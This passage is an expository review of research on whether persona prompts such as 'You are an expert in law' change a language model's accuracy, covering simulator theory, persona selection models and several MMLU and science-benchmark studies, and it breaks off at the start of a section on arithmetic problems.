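# Whether prompting a language model into an expert persona changes what it can do

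## Models, characters and the question of ability

A persona prompt is an instruction that tells a language model who to be, such as "You are an expert in law" or "You are a patient primary-school teacher". The persona is an expert persona when its stated expertise matches the task. Users often begin requests this way to get a better answer, but experimental results conflict on whether they get one. The disagreement is partly over measurements and partly due to the phrase "a better answer", which covers several outcomes that need different tests.

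Under English contract law, a seller who promises to keep an offer open for a week may withdraw it after two days if the buyer hasn't yet accepted, unless the buyer gave her something in return for the promise. Suppose a user asks a model whether the seller may do this, ten times with no persona as a baseline and ten times with "You are an expert in law" in front of the question. Repetition matters because a model picks its words partly at random and can answer the same question differently each time.

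The model might get the law wrong in all ten plain attempts and right in all ten expert ones, in which case the persona would have elicited an answer that did not otherwise appear. It might instead be wrong all twenty times, even though the expert answers mention consideration and revocation, cite a case, and include the caveats a solicitor would add. A reader who knows no contract law could not tell that these answers only sound better. A third possibility is that the model gets the answer right in three of the ten plain attempts and eight of the ten expert ones. It could then already give the right answer without the persona, which only makes that answer more frequent.

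Checking responses against an answer key identifies those that sound good but are wrong. Telling whether a persona makes a new answer possible or only makes an existing one more frequent takes repeated attempts. The usual measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If each attempt without the persona has an independent 30% chance of success, the chance that ten attempts include a correct answer is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97%. If the persona raises the chance per attempt to 80%, the figure for ten attempts is practically 100%. The persona therefore adds fifty percentage points for someone who asks once, but under three for someone who asks ten times and can recognise the right answer. Pass@k is misleading when there are few possible answers, because ten random guesses at a yes-or-no question will almost always include the correct one. For the contract question,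 a grader would also have to ask for the reason.

### What training fixes and what a prompt changes

A language model takes a stretch of text and computes a probability for each token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, write this probability as P(wₙ₊₁ | w₁ … wₙ), where w₁ … wₙ is the text so far. To produce an answer, the software draws one token from this distribution, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The model computes the probabilities using its weights, which are numbers set during training that don't change in ordinary use.

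A persona prompt such as "You are an expert in law" changes the model's input but not its weights. Some prompts add information, such as a textbook chapter or a worked method, but a bare persona prompt like this one contains almost no information about law.

Developers set the weights in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text in a vast collection of books, articles, code and forum discussions. This produces a base model, which has no settled habit of answering questions. Given a question, it may continue with an answer or with another question, as in an exam paper. Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant or a reasoning model by adjusting the weights to make the responses its developers want more probable. A post-trained model that answers as an assistant is called a chat model. The practice of typing "You are an expert" developed with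 a base model, but nearly everyone who does it today is using a chat model.

Performance is how well a model does on a given test under given conditions. Capability, or ability, is what the model can do, and performance is evidence of it. A high score on questions the model has not seen before, with guessing ruled out, shows that it has the capability. A low score is weaker evidence, because the model may lack the capability, the format may have interfered, or the text may have implied a speaker who would get the question wrong. Elicitation is the search for the prompt, format or training that brings out a capability. Philosophers disagree about what "can" means in claims about ability, but anyone interpreting a test score needs to distinguish capability from performance, whoever is right.

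### Where expert prompts came from

GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, was a base model with no assistant to address, so people prompted it by writing the opening of a document whose natural continuation would contain what they wanted. The technique spread through blogs and social media, among users of OpenAI's API and of AI Dungeon, a text-adventure game that ran on the model. *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models* (Reynolds and McDonell, 2021) was an early paper to describe it systematically.

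Reynolds and McDonell disputed one interpretation of OpenAI's results. OpenAI had put solved examples before each question, and GPT-3's scores rose with the number of examples, as if it were learning the task from them. Reynolds and McDonell argued that this could not be right for many tasks, since a few sentence pairs are not enough to teach anyone French. They concluded that the examples must mostly show the model which of the tasks it has already learned to perform. If so, a prompt with no examples should work as well, provided that it specifies the task clearly enough.

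They tested this on French-to-English translation with two versions of GPT-3, Babbage and the larger Curie. The BLEU scores below measure, from 0 to 100, how closely a machine translation overlaps with a human one.

| Prompt | Babbage | Curie |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's format, no examples | 15.9 | 18.7 |
| OpenAI's format, ten examples | 25.1 | 27.9 |
| "French:" and "English:" labels, no examples | 23.5 | 33.3 |
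| "French:" and "English:" labels, ten examples | 24.1 | 33.4 |
| Master translator, no examples | 26.5 | 32.9 |

The last row is a precursor of the expert prompt. It presents the French phrase and continues: "The masterful French translator flawlessly translates the phrase into English:". Compared with OpenAI's format without examples, this prompt scored more than ten points higher on Babbage, the smaller model, and more than fourteen points higher on Curie. But the plain labels, which mention no translator, account for most of that gain. Compared with those labels, the prompt scored 3.0 points higher on Babbage and 0.4 lower on Curie.

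Reynolds and McDonell noticed that when OpenAI's format failed, GPT-3 often did not translate at all. It would continue with another French sentence, or with blanks and underscores as if for a student to fill in. An average BLEU score mixes these non-attempts with poor translations, and Reynolds and McDonell did not separate the two, though they urged future benchmarks to do so. The three-point gain on Babbage may therefore come from better translations or from more frequent ones. It may also come from chance, since the experiment used one language pair and one test set and gave no estimate of error. The experiment is good evidence that a prompt must make the task unmistakable, but it gives little reason to think that the word "masterful" had much effect.

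Reynolds and McDonell still saw a use for characters in prompts. They pointed out that GPT-3's output follows the distribution of ways in which any person could continue a text, rather than the ways one particular person would. They therefore advised writing prompts that rule out unwanted continuations, and a well-known figure or situation rules out many at once. For example, a user can ask Mahatma Gandhi a moral question to get an answer from a certain standpoint. A user who wants a thorough, simple discussion in which the speakers are willing to correct mistakes can stage it between a teacher and a student, because those roles imply those traits.

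Reynolds and McDonell also offered a template that has GPT-3 choose an expert. In it, a narrator puts a question to an "Expert Generator", a machine that finds the person best qualified to answer, and GPT-3 fills in the name. When the question was how humankind should make sure that artificial general intelligence is aligned with human aims, GPT-3 filled in Elon Musk. They reported no scores for this template.

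An early report about GPT-3 and sorting rests on the same logic, though the prompt imitated a program rather than an expert. According to the report, GPT-3 sorted lists of numbers more accurately when the prompt looked like the output of a Python program that calls a sorting function than when it asked for a sorted list in plain words. The proposed explanation was that people make mistakes when they sort lists by hand, while the output of a sorting program contains none, so the model would continue the program-like prompt with a more accurate list.

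The finding has not held up well. In a later rerun with lists of ten numbers, davinci-002, another OpenAI model, got about 60% right with or without the Python framing. With thirty-two solved examples, its score oddly fell to about 25%. On the base version of Mixtral 8x7B, an open model from the company Mistral, no kind of prompt beat another by more than the margin of error. The tester guessed that beyond a certain size, models may already do about as well as they can on such problems, however they are prompted.

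### Simulator theory

Reynolds and McDonell wrote about the subject again two years later, with Murray Shanahan of DeepMind and Imperial College London. By then the idea of a model as many possible authors had grown into a general account called simulator theory, which Shanahan and colleagues credit to a 2022 essay by the pseudonymous writer janus.

A base model is trained to predict text from physicists, schoolchildren, liars, novelists and computer logs, so a good one must be able to continue a document as any of these sources would. The theory therefore separates two things that people often conflate when they talk about "the AI", the simulator and the character. The simulator generates the text, and Shanahan and colleagues define it as the base model together with the procedure that samples from it and a suitable interface. The character, or simulacrum, is the speaker or author whose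 text the model is producing at the moment. A common comparison is that the simulator relates to its characters roughly as the laws of motion relate to the things that move. The same laws govern a stone and a mathematician, so a stone's inability to do mathematics doesn't show that the laws forbid it.

Shanahan and colleagues use a game of twenty questions to show that a chatbot's character need not be settled in advance. In their example, a person asks a chatbot to think of an object and then tries to guess it. A human player would pick an object and stick to it, but the chatbot only makes each yes or no fit its earlier answers, without having chosen an object. If the guesser gives up, asks for the object and then regenerates the reply, the chatbot will sometimes name a different object that fits the earlier answers equally well. Shanahan and colleagues hold that roles work the same way.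 The model maintains a range of characters that fit the conversation so far, and each new line narrows that range. On this view, a persona prompt narrows it early and substantially.

A language model can produce characters of any skill level, from none up to the limit of its own ability. Unskilled characters are included because a model that is better at predicting children's homework reproduces the children's mistakes more faithfully. A poor answer to one prompt is therefore evidence about the character that prompt called up, but rather weak evidence about the best the model could do. Shanahan and colleagues express the relation as an inequality, in which the simulator can do at least as much as all its possible characters combined.

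That inequality does not determine how high the ceiling is or how to write a prompt that reaches it. A prompt that names an expert may not produce one. A predictor given the words "I am an expert in law" should continue as the people who write such words tend to continue, and some of those people are not lawyers. The Expert Generator is a small example of this problem, since GPT-3 supplied a famous man for a technical question when a researcher would have been a better choice. A character also cannot report information that the model's weights do not contain. Shanahan and colleagues describe a model whose training ended before Argentina won the 2022 football World Cup, and which names France, the 2018 winner, as champion. Telling this model that it is a football expert will not give it the 2022 result.

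Simulator theory was also built for base models. Shanahan and colleagues limit their paper to models that have only been pretrained, and they mention later training mainly as a way to curb unacceptable output. Most users, however, interact with a model whose developers have worked hard to make it play the same character every time.

### The persona selection model

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) apply the idea to chat models in *The Persona Selection Model*. They work at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and do not claim the core idea as their own. In their account, the helpful speaker in a chat window is also a character, called the Assistant, and post-training refines the model's representation of that character.

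The formal version of the persona selection model is probabilistic. Pretraining gives the model a distribution over characters, including many hypotheses about whether an assistant in a dialogue might be, for example, helpful, rude or manipulative. Each post-training example then serves as evidence. If the example pairs a question with a careful and accurate reply, the hypotheses under which the Assistant would reply that way gain weight, and the others lose it. The result is still a distribution, though a narrower one, and the text of the current conversation, including any persona prompt, can shift it further.

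Lu and others (2025), cited by Marks and colleagues, found a direction in a model's internal activity that tracks how assistant-like the current speaker is. The Assistant is at one extreme, close to helpful, professional human types, and the same direction exists in the base model before any post-training. If that is right, a chat model already starts close to the kind of character an expert prompt is meant to produce. Other evidence suggests that a model keeps its wider repertoire of characters after post-training. When Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 a request for a poem about cats without the usual chat formatting, it treated the request as a line in a programming file and wrote the rest of the file.

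Marks and colleagues discuss the odd mistakes of chat models, such as claiming that 9.11 is larger than 9.9 or miscounting the letter R in "strawberry", by comparing them to a story in which a character says that water boils at 50°C. The author may have known better and wanted the character to be wrong, or may have believed it too and been unable to write a character who knew better. Changing the character would fix the first kind of error but not the second. Marks and colleagues think the miscounted letters are the second kind, where the Assistant lacks a fact because the model lacks it. A character may have an expert's intentions, but the model's own capabilities limit how well it can carry them out.

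Marks and colleagues say that post-training can also teach new capabilities, so selection is not the whole of the theory. For example, no character in the pretraining text knew the exact syntax Claude uses to call external tools, so post-training had to supply it. They regard the question of how much else is new as unsettled. Many developers think that post-training mainly elicits capabilities the base model already has. On this view, a base model trained on both good and bad code can write both, but often writes bad code because bad code is common, and post-training makes it write good code more often. Marks and colleagues cite one result in favour of this view, from Guo and others (2025), in which models struggled to learn encryption schemes that were rare in their pretraining data. They cite one against it, from Donoway and others (2025), in which small base models given further training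 on hard chess puzzles seemed to acquire the skill from scratch. They also expect the case for pure elicitation to weaken as developers spend more on post-training.

The theory also leaves open what happens when a user tells a chat model "You are an expert in law". A lawyer might replace the Assistant, or the Assistant might play a lawyer, since Marks and colleagues allow for characters that play other characters. A lawyer who replaced the Assistant could in principle know things that the Assistant would get wrong. But if the Assistant is playing a lawyer, only its manner changes and its knowledge of law stays the same, so its answers would probably sound better without being more accurate.

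### Selecting a character and carrying it out

Zhang, You and colleagues (2026), in *R2A*, turn the persona selection model into a formula. They wanted to explain why one and the same persona prompt helped on some tasks, did little on others and did harm on a few. Let x be the task and its context, p the persona prompt, z the character that the model adopts for this task, and τ the full response. Then

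π(τ | x, p) = ∫ q(z | x, p) · P(τ | x, z) dz

The left side is the probability of a given response. On the right, q(z | x, p) is the probability that this task and prompt select the character z, and P(τ | x, z) is the probability that the model produces that response when playing z. Zhang and colleagues call these factors persona selection and persona realization. The integral sums their product over all possible characters. Because p appears only in the first factor, using the formula means assuming that a persona prompt affects which character answers and has no separate effect on how well that character performs.

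To get a score out of this, let U(x, z) be the average score of character z on task x. The effect of adding a persona prompt A to the default condition 0 is then

Δ(x) = ∫ [q_A(z | x) − q₀(z | x)] · U(x, z) dz

which is the shift in selection, weighted by how good each character is at the task.

With only two characters, the integral becomes a weighted average, which can be illustrated with invented numbers. Suppose a novice answers 30% of questions correctly and an expert 80%. A base model that is equally likely to produce either character scores 0.5 × 30 + 0.5 × 80 = 55%. A persona prompt that makes the expert 90% likely raises the score to 0.1 × 30 + 0.9 × 80 = 75%, a gain of twenty points. If post-training has already made the expert 95% likely in a chat model, that model scores 77.5% without a persona. A prompt that raises the probability to 97% yields 78.5%, a gain of one point. On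 a test of a thousand questions, the standard error of such a model's score is about 1.3 points, so an ordinary comparison of two scores would probably not detect the gain.

The theory can thus predict that the same prompt, with the same two characters, will produce large gains in base models and almost none in chat models. Neither model scores above 80%, because the prompt doesn't make the expert any better. Raising that limit requires better realization, which means more training, or information in the prompt that the model did not have. An ignorant persona may also greatly lower the score of a model that an expert persona would barely improve. In this example, a prompt that made the novice 90% likely would lower the chat model's score from 77.5% to 35%.

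A persona prompt can change a model's score this way only if the characters differ in how well they do the task. If the questions are so easy, or so far beyond the model's ability, that novice and expert score the same, U(x, z) is equal for both and shifting selection between them doesn't change the score. A persona prompt that has no effect may therefore mean that the model was already answering as the expert, or that no other character would have done better on that task.

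The formula's weakness is that nobody observes z directly, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge. One can choose the selection probabilities and the characters' skills after the fact to fit a large gain, a small gain or a loss. A baseline score does not determine these values either. A chat model split evenly between a character that is right 70% of the time and one that is right 85% of the time also scores 77.5%, but a prompt that makes the better character 90% likely would raise this model's score to 83.5%. The assumption that p acts only through selection may also be wrong. A persona prompt may lead the model to write at greater length or work through a problem in steps. One can always redescribe such a change as a change of character, but doing so makes the assumption impossible to refute.

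The theory is more useful when someone fixes the numbers in advance, because it then rules out some results. Suppose a base model and a chat model have the same pretraining, and post-training only made the expert more likely, as in the example. The expert persona should then help the base model far more than the chat model, and should close much of the gap between them on single answers. If the chat model keeps its lead even when the prompt has made the expert almost certain in the base model, then post-training has changed what the expert can do.

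## Expert personas on exam questions

Multiple-choice exams are scored only on the answers a model picks, so sounding like an expert doesn't raise its score. Researchers often use MMLU, a set of four-option questions in 57 subjects, including professional law and college physics. Since each question belongs to a subject, they can also check whether a persona does better in its own field than outside it.

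### Bare personas on MMLU

*When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful* (Zheng, Pei and colleagues, 2023) tested 162 personas on 2,410 MMLU questions, balanced across 26 subjects. The personas were 112 occupations, such as lawyer, physicist and shoemaker, and 50 relationships, such as mother, classmate and boss. Each persona was tried in four wordings, which were "You are a lawyer", "You are talking to a lawyer" and a version of each with the word "Imagine" added. The baseline prompt contained no persona. The 2024 revision covers nine open models from four families (Flan-T5, Llama 3, Mistral and Qwen2.5), none of them a base model.

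Zheng and colleagues compared the personas with a mixed-effects regression, which has roughly this form:

accuracy = β₀ + β_p + u_m + ε

Here β₀ is the expected accuracy without a persona, β_p is the change associated with persona p, u_m accounts for some models being more accurate than others, and ε is the remaining error. None of the 162 personas had a β_p significantly above zero. About four would normally pass a 2.5% threshold for improvement by chance, but the comparisons share a baseline, so they are not independent.

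Zheng and colleagues found somewhat different results when they analysed each model separately. Most personas made no significant difference to accuracy, and some lowered it, as the ecologist persona did on Mistral. Harmful personas were more common on the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3, while no persona had a significant effect on the 7- and 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models.

An average over all subjects could hide a real benefit, since a lawyer persona might help with law questions and hurt elsewhere. Zheng and colleagues therefore tested whether personas did better on questions from their own domain. They did, but the coefficient was only 0.004, which means a legal persona would answer four more law questions correctly per thousand than an unrelated persona. An effect this small is detectable only because 162 personas in four wordings produce about 1.6 million answers per model. The test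 compared personas with each other, so it does not show that the matching persona beat the baseline.

Prompts that described the listener did slightly better than prompts that described the speaker. A model told that it was talking to a lawyer was, if anything, more accurate than one told that it was a lawyer. One would expect the reverse if personas worked by calling up a more knowledgeable character, which is the usual reason for using expert prompts.

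The prompts also told the models to give only the number of the chosen option. This makes the experiment a cleaner test of what a model can answer immediately, because a persona can't raise the score by leading the model to write a longer answer or work through the problem. But it also excludes one way personas might help in ordinary use, and some experiments that let models write out their reasoning report gains on mathematics. Zheng and colleagues' null result is strongest for short factual questions answered without written reasoning.

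The 2023 version of the paper, which tested Flan-T5, Llama 2 and OPT, concluded that social roles consistently improved performance. The revision, which tested mostly newer models, reports no improvement. The reversal shows how much a general claim about personas can depend on which models a researcher tests. Because some of the questions changed along with the models, it is not evidence that personas stopped working as models improved.

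### Choosing the best persona after the fact

One result looks much more favourable to personas. For each question, Zheng and colleagues picked the persona that had done best on it, and combining these choices raised accuracy significantly above the baseline. Because the personas were picked after their answers had been scored, this does not establish that nearly every question has a right expert, or that the model has knowledge it can use only when given that persona.

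But this procedure uses the answer key to choose the persona. Like pass@k, it is misleading when there are few possible answers. Ten independent random guesses at a four-option question include the right answer with probability 1 − 0.75¹⁰, or about 94%. A set of 162 personas that guessed independently at random would therefore score close to 100% if someone picked the best one for each question afterwards.

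Real personas' answers are strongly correlated, so the 94% only illustrates the direction of the bias. Zheng and colleagues found that different personas got very similar sets of questions right in Llama 3, Mistral and Qwen2.5, but diverged more in Flan-T5. But even a little variation is enough to produce a gain. Suppose a model answers 90% of questions the same way under every persona, and on the other 10% the wording of the prompt leads it to one of the four options at random. A typical persona gets a quarter of that 10% right, which adds 2.5 points to its accuracy. Choosing the best of many personas for each question gets nearly all of them right, which adds nearly 10 points. That is a gain of nearly 7.5 points, even though all the personas are equally accurate on average.

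For a fairer test, researchers have to choose the persona before anyone looks at the answer. Zheng and colleagues tried several ways of doing this. They trained one classifier to recognise a question's subject, then used the persona that had done best on that subject in the training questions. They trained a second classifier to predict directly which personas would succeed. They also asked a model to pick its own expert before answering. These methods often did no better than choosing a persona at random.

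In the 2023 version, the first classifier identified the subject of 78.1% of the test questions, so telling a law question from a chemistry question was probably not the main difficulty. If a lawyer persona reliably answered law questions that the baseline got wrong, this would be among the easiest patterns for such a method to exploit. A better classifier might still find a subtler pattern. Zheng and colleagues also reported in that version that choosing the persona whose prompt most resembled the question worked about as well as choosing the best persona for each question. In the revision, this similarity is still the strongest predictor of accuracy they examined, but its correlation with accuracy is low. They conclude that the effect of a persona on a given question may be largely random.

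### Separating a persona from its wording

Rewording a prompt can change a model's answers even when the meaning stays the same. A difference in score between "You are a lawyer" and no persona may therefore come from the wording rather than the expertise. To control for this, Luz de Araujo and Roth (2024), in *Helpful assistant or fruitful facilitator?*, used "helpful assistant" and 29 GPT-4 paraphrases of it as control personas. All 30 mean much the same, so differences between their scores indicate how much wording alone matters.

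They compared these controls with 162 other personas on seven chat models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. This list differs from the 162 personas used by Zheng and colleagues and includes many nationalities, religions and political views. On every model and dataset, scores varied more across the ordinary personas than across the controls, which mostly stayed close to the no-persona baseline. The widest gap was 38.56 percentage points, between GPT-3.5's scores as an "asexual person" (the highest) and as a "person with fascism ideology" (the lowest) on TruthfulQA, a test of 817 questions that invite popular misconceptions.

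So the content of a persona can matter, at least when the persona is extreme. Some of that gap may come from refusals, which the fascist persona prompted more often than any other ideological persona. GPT-4's scores varied much less across personas than GPT-3.5's. Averaged over TruthfulQA, MMLU and a test of social bias, GPT-4's best and worst personas were 4.58 points apart, compared with 20.77 for GPT-3.5.

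To compare expert personas, Luz de Araujo and Roth averaged scores over the models and ranked all 193 conditions (162 personas, 30 controls and the no-persona baseline). Rank 1 is the best. The table gives the ranks on the MMLU subjects closest to each kind of expertise.

| Subjects | No persona | Matching experts, average | Best matching expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| Computer science | 22 | 22.66 | 5 |
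| Psychology | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Health | 1 | 58.6 | 4 |

The best expert beat the baseline in three of the four groups, but it was again identified only after the scores were known. Law had two personas, technology had three and health had eleven. Psychology had one, so it was the only group where the expert was fixed in advance, and that expert came first. In the other three groups, the average expert did worse than no persona. The health average was poor partly because the group included a dentist, a veterinarian and an optometrist, who are not obvious experts on the typical medical exam question.

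The expert personas ranked lower outside their specialities. The law personas had an average rank of 44 on the humanities questions and 75 on MMLU as a whole, where no persona ranked first. Ranks can exaggerate differences, because dozens of conditions may lie within a point of each other. Even so, these ranks are hard to reconcile with the idea that calling a model an expert improves its answers in general.

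The paraphrases are also a fairly weak control. They test the effect of changing the wording while the role stays the same, but a persona prompt also adds a new fact about the speaker. Testing whether the expertise in that fact matters requires comparison with personas whose facts are irrelevant to the task.

### Three tests of what a persona should do

Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues added such personas in *Principled Personas* (2025). They first reviewed 21 papers that used personas to improve performance, and found that 15 had tested only OpenAI models and some had not tested models without a persona. They then proposed three tests based on how a persona prompt should affect a model.

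Let M(p, T) be a model's score on task T with persona p, and let ∅ stand for no persona. The expertise advantage is the difference that the persona makes:

Adv(p, T) = M(p, T) − M(∅, T)

Luz de Araujo and colleagues hold that a persona with expertise in the task's subject should not lower a model's performance. They do not require it to raise performance, because a good model should answer competently without being told it is an expert.

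Robustness concerns personas with irrelevant attributes, such as a name or a favourite colour. If I_T is a set of such personas, then

Rob(I_T, T) = min Adv(p, T), taken over all p in I_T

This is the worst change that any irrelevant persona in the set causes. It should be zero, because a person's favourite colour has nothing to do with chemistry.

Fidelity measures whether personas rank in the order their descriptions imply. Someone with a college education should do better than someone who left after primary school, and an expert in the subject better than an expert in another one. If O_attr is the expected order of a set of personas P, and O_M the order of their actual scores, then

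Fid(P) = τ(O_attr, O_M)

where τ is Kendall's rank correlation. To compute it when there are no ties, one takes every pair of personas, subtracts the number of pairs in the wrong order from the number in the right order, and divides by the total number of pairs. Six education levels make 15 pairs. If 12 are in the expected order and 3 are reversed, τ is (12 − 3)/15 = 0.6. A perfect order gives 1 and a completely reversed one gives −1.

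Luz de Araujo and colleagues ran the tests on nine chat models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families, with 2 to 72 billion parameters. The 27 tasks contained 21,575 questions on factual knowledge, logic and mathematics. Fourteen came from MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU.

Luz de Araujo and colleagues used two kinds of expert. Static experts matched the task as a whole, as in "You are an expert in biology". For dynamic experts, Gemma 2 read each question and wrote three descriptions of increasing specialisation, which the researchers call broad, focused and niche. A question about Crete in the Bronze Age might get an expert in history, one in ancient history and one in Minoan civilisation.

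### What happened to the experts

Expert personas improved the score or made no significant difference in 78% to 100% of tasks, depending on the model and the type of expert. This isn't strong support for expert prompts, because a persona with no effect would appear significantly harmful in only about one task in forty under a two-sided test at the 5% level.

Expert personas worked best on Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters. Dynamic experts never significantly reduced its performance, and focused experts significantly improved it on 37% of tasks, far more than chance would produce. On Gemma 2 with 27 billion parameters, niche experts significantly reduced performance on 22% of tasks and improved it on half as many. Across models, expert personas tended to help or do no harm in history, and to harm or make no difference in physics and engineering.

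Luz de Araujo and colleagues also fitted a regression across all models and tasks, and found that focused and niche expert personas produced significant gains on average. Broad and static experts, which are closest to what users type from habit, had positive effects too small to distinguish from zero.

The gains from focused and niche experts may not come from expertise alone, because those personas also contain information about the question. "You are an expert in elastic collisions" indicates which part of physics to use. One set of tasks required models to answer from a passage that contradicted real-world facts, and one of the example personas given to Gemma 2 to help it write its own was an expert in applying information from text passages "even if it contradicts your prior knowledge". That phrase is an instruction for doing the task and would probably help without the word "expert".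 A fair comparison would give the baseline the same hint in a neutral form, such as "This question is about elastic collisions". Without it, the experiment can't separate the effect of expertise from that of the hint.

### Names and favourite colours

The irrelevant personas were based on twelve names, such as Gustavo and Fatima, and six favourite colours. In the worst cases they lowered a model's score by almost 30 percentage points. Larger models were not reliably more robust. The share of tasks with a significant effect ranged from 14%, for colours on the smallest Qwen2.5 model, to 59%, for colours on the largest Llama model and names on a smaller one.

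The robustness measure somewhat overstates the problem because it takes the worst of twelve names or six colours, the reverse of choosing the best of 162 personas. If the names had no effect and each had an independent 2.5% chance of falling significantly below the baseline, at least one would do so in about 26% of tasks. Correlated errors would lower that figure. But chance doesn't easily explain 59%, let alone a drop of nearly 30 points. The regression, which averages over the personas instead of taking the worst, also showed significant losses from names and colours.

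Some of the losses may come from the scoring. Luz de Araujo and colleagues used a program to search each response for an answer in an expected form. If a name or colour led a model to phrase its answer differently, the model could lose marks even when the answer was right.

Given these results, an expert persona may score below the no-persona baseline simply because any sentence about the speaker would lower the score. If it matches the baseline, its expertise may have offset a loss that a name alone would have caused. In the regression by Luz de Araujo and colleagues, expert personas scored higher than irrelevant ones and slightly higher than the baseline, so the content of the persona does seem to affect the score.

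The study also tested three ways to make the models more robust. The first added an instruction that irrelevant attributes should not affect the quality of the answer. The second had the model answer without a persona and then revise the answer in character, and the third combined the two. On the two models with at least 70 billion parameters, the methods reduced the damage from irrelevant personas and kept expert personas from making answers worse. On the smaller models, they generally made things worse.

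### Education levels

The results on education are the clearest sign that models can adjust their accuracy to a persona. In the 2024 experiment, Luz de Araujo and Roth found that MMLU scores, averaged across models, rose with each level of education in the persona. For example, graduate personas scored higher than college personas, which scored higher than high school personas.

The 2025 results are less consistent. The personas covered six education levels, from "uneducated" to graduate, and the largest Llama and Gemma models put them in a significantly correct order in 51% to 88% of tasks. Smaller models from those families mostly showed no significant order, and no Qwen model did. A regression found no significant effect of model size on this kind of fidelity.

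On average, each step up in a persona's education raised scores by 0.7 percentage points. At that rate, the five steps from the uneducated persona to the graduate would add about 3.5 points. But the graduate persona did not follow the order, so the last step did not bring the expected gain. This would be expected if the default assistant already answers at about the level of an educated person.

The other two orderings were weaker. Each step in the expert's field, from unrelated to related to the right one, added 0.2 points. Each step from broad to niche specialisation added 0.8 points, but the specialisation order was not significant in 74% to 88% of tasks. Some of that 0.8-point gain may come from hints about the question, since more specialised descriptions are also more informative.

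### How far the two large studies disagree

Zheng and colleagues state in their paper's subtitle that personas do not improve performance, while Luz de Araujo and colleagues report that expert personas usually have positive or non-significant effects. Much of the apparent conflict arises because Zheng and colleagues count a persona that changes nothing as a failure to help, whereas Luz de Araujo and colleagues count it as meeting the requirement of doing no harm.

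The two groups' measurements agree more closely than their conclusions do. Neither found a significant average gain from simple expert personas such as "You are an expert in biology" or "You are a biologist". Both found a small benefit from matching the persona to the subject. Zheng and colleagues estimated it at 0.4 percentage points. Luz de Araujo and colleagues estimated a gain of 0.2 points for each of the two steps from an expert in an unrelated field to one in the right field, which also adds up to 0.4. The exact match is a coincidence, since the models, questions and regressions differ, but both estimates are far too small for a user to notice.

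Luz de Araujo and colleagues report gains that Zheng and colleagues do not, mainly from personas written for each question. Zheng and colleagues did not test such personas, and their most specific ones were roles such as geneticist or statistician. The results are compatible on this point because they concern different prompts.

The two studies differ on irrelevant personas. Zheng and colleagues found that most irrelevant roles, such as baker, mason and tailor, made no significant difference, whereas names and colours often hurt performance in the later experiment. The worst-case measure explains part of this difference. The format may explain more, because a model that may reply only with an option number has fewer ways to go wrong than one that writes out a solution. Testing both sets of personas under both formats would settle the question, but nobody has yet done so.

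### Tests from 2026

Work on smaller models has continued to find large and inconsistent effects. *Prompt Sensitivity and Answer Consistency of Small Open-Source Language Models (2026)* compared several styles of prompt on medical questions, and telling the model to respond as a practising physician gave the worst results. On MedQA, a medical exam benchmark, Phi-3 Mini scored 48.0% when asked directly and 26.5% when told to respond as a physician, close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options. The role-play must have stopped the model from using its medical knowledge or from giving an answer in a form that the scoring recognised, since a prompt can't remove knowledge from the weights. Expert personas also lowered MMLU scores in *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy (2026)*, though that paper is mainly of interest for its results on open-ended work.

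In *The Persona Paradox (2026)*, medical personas such as an emergency department physician raised accuracy by up to about 20% on critical care tasks and lowered it by similar amounts in primary care. Better medical knowledge should help in both settings. If a persona made the model treat more patients as urgent, accuracy would rise where most cases are emergencies and fall where few are. The result therefore looks more like a change in judgement than a gain in knowledge, although the experiment did not isolate that explanation.

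Stronger models seem less sensitive to personas. *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?* (2026) used demographic personas, so it does not directly test professional expertise. Frontier models' scores differed by at most 0.8 points between personas. Among smaller models, Llama 3.1 8B gained 10.4 points on average from having a persona, while others lost accuracy.

*Scientific Agents* (Kassis, 2026) is the most direct test of expertise on a current model. Kassis works at K-Dense, a company that publishes 503 profiles for scientific professions. A typical profile covers a profession's methods, tools and common mistakes in about 2,500 words, far more detail than a bare persona. Kassis tested 100 of the profiles on Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, using 4,488 questions from nine sets of science problems. The model could reason before answering, at a low effort setting.

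Each question appeared under five conditions. One used the full profile for the matching profession, and another only its opening sentence, such as "You are an experienced bioinformatician". The other three used a general guide to scientific rigour, a full profile from an unrelated profession, and the baseline "You are a helpful assistant". This baseline is a minimal persona, so the experiment does not compare an expert persona with no persona at all.

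Averaged over the nine sets, the matching profile scored 0.6 percentage points below the baseline prompt, "You are a helpful assistant", with a 95% interval from −1.5 to +0.2. It scored 0.5 points below its own opening sentence used alone, which implies that the one-sentence expert was only about 0.1 points below the baseline. The matching profile also scored 0.3 points below the unrelated one. There was no sign that the right profession helped, even when the prompt included pages of professional advice. With the full profiles, each successful query cost 2.2 to 4.5 times as much.

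Some of the question sets left little room for improvement. On the chemistry set, the model scored above 90% in every condition. There was more room on SuperGPQA, a hard set covering many disciplines, where the model scored 71.4% with the baseline and 72.2% with the profile. The interval for that difference ran from −0.6 to +2.1 points. Kassis's employer makes the profiles, which gives him an incentive to report a benefit.

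He also gave the model 60 bioinformatics problems that required it to run software and analyse data. Over three runs it solved 56.7% with the baseline and 46.7% with the bioinformatician profile. Much of that drop came from attempts hitting time and token limits, because the software resent the long profile at every step. In the first run, about 88% of the attempts that finished within the limits succeeded in each condition. But the excluded attempts differed between conditions, so this comparison can't show that the model reasoned equally well with and without the profile.

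## Expert personas on arithmetic and reasoning problems

Zheng and colleagues found no benefit from personas on MMLU, but they told the models to reply with only an option number. On arithmetic and logic problems, a model often does better if it writes out its working, because each intermediate result becomes part of the input for the next step. A persona that leads a model to write more working could therefore raise its score without making it more expert. The largest reported gains from personas are on arithmetic and logic problems.

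### A teacher and a student

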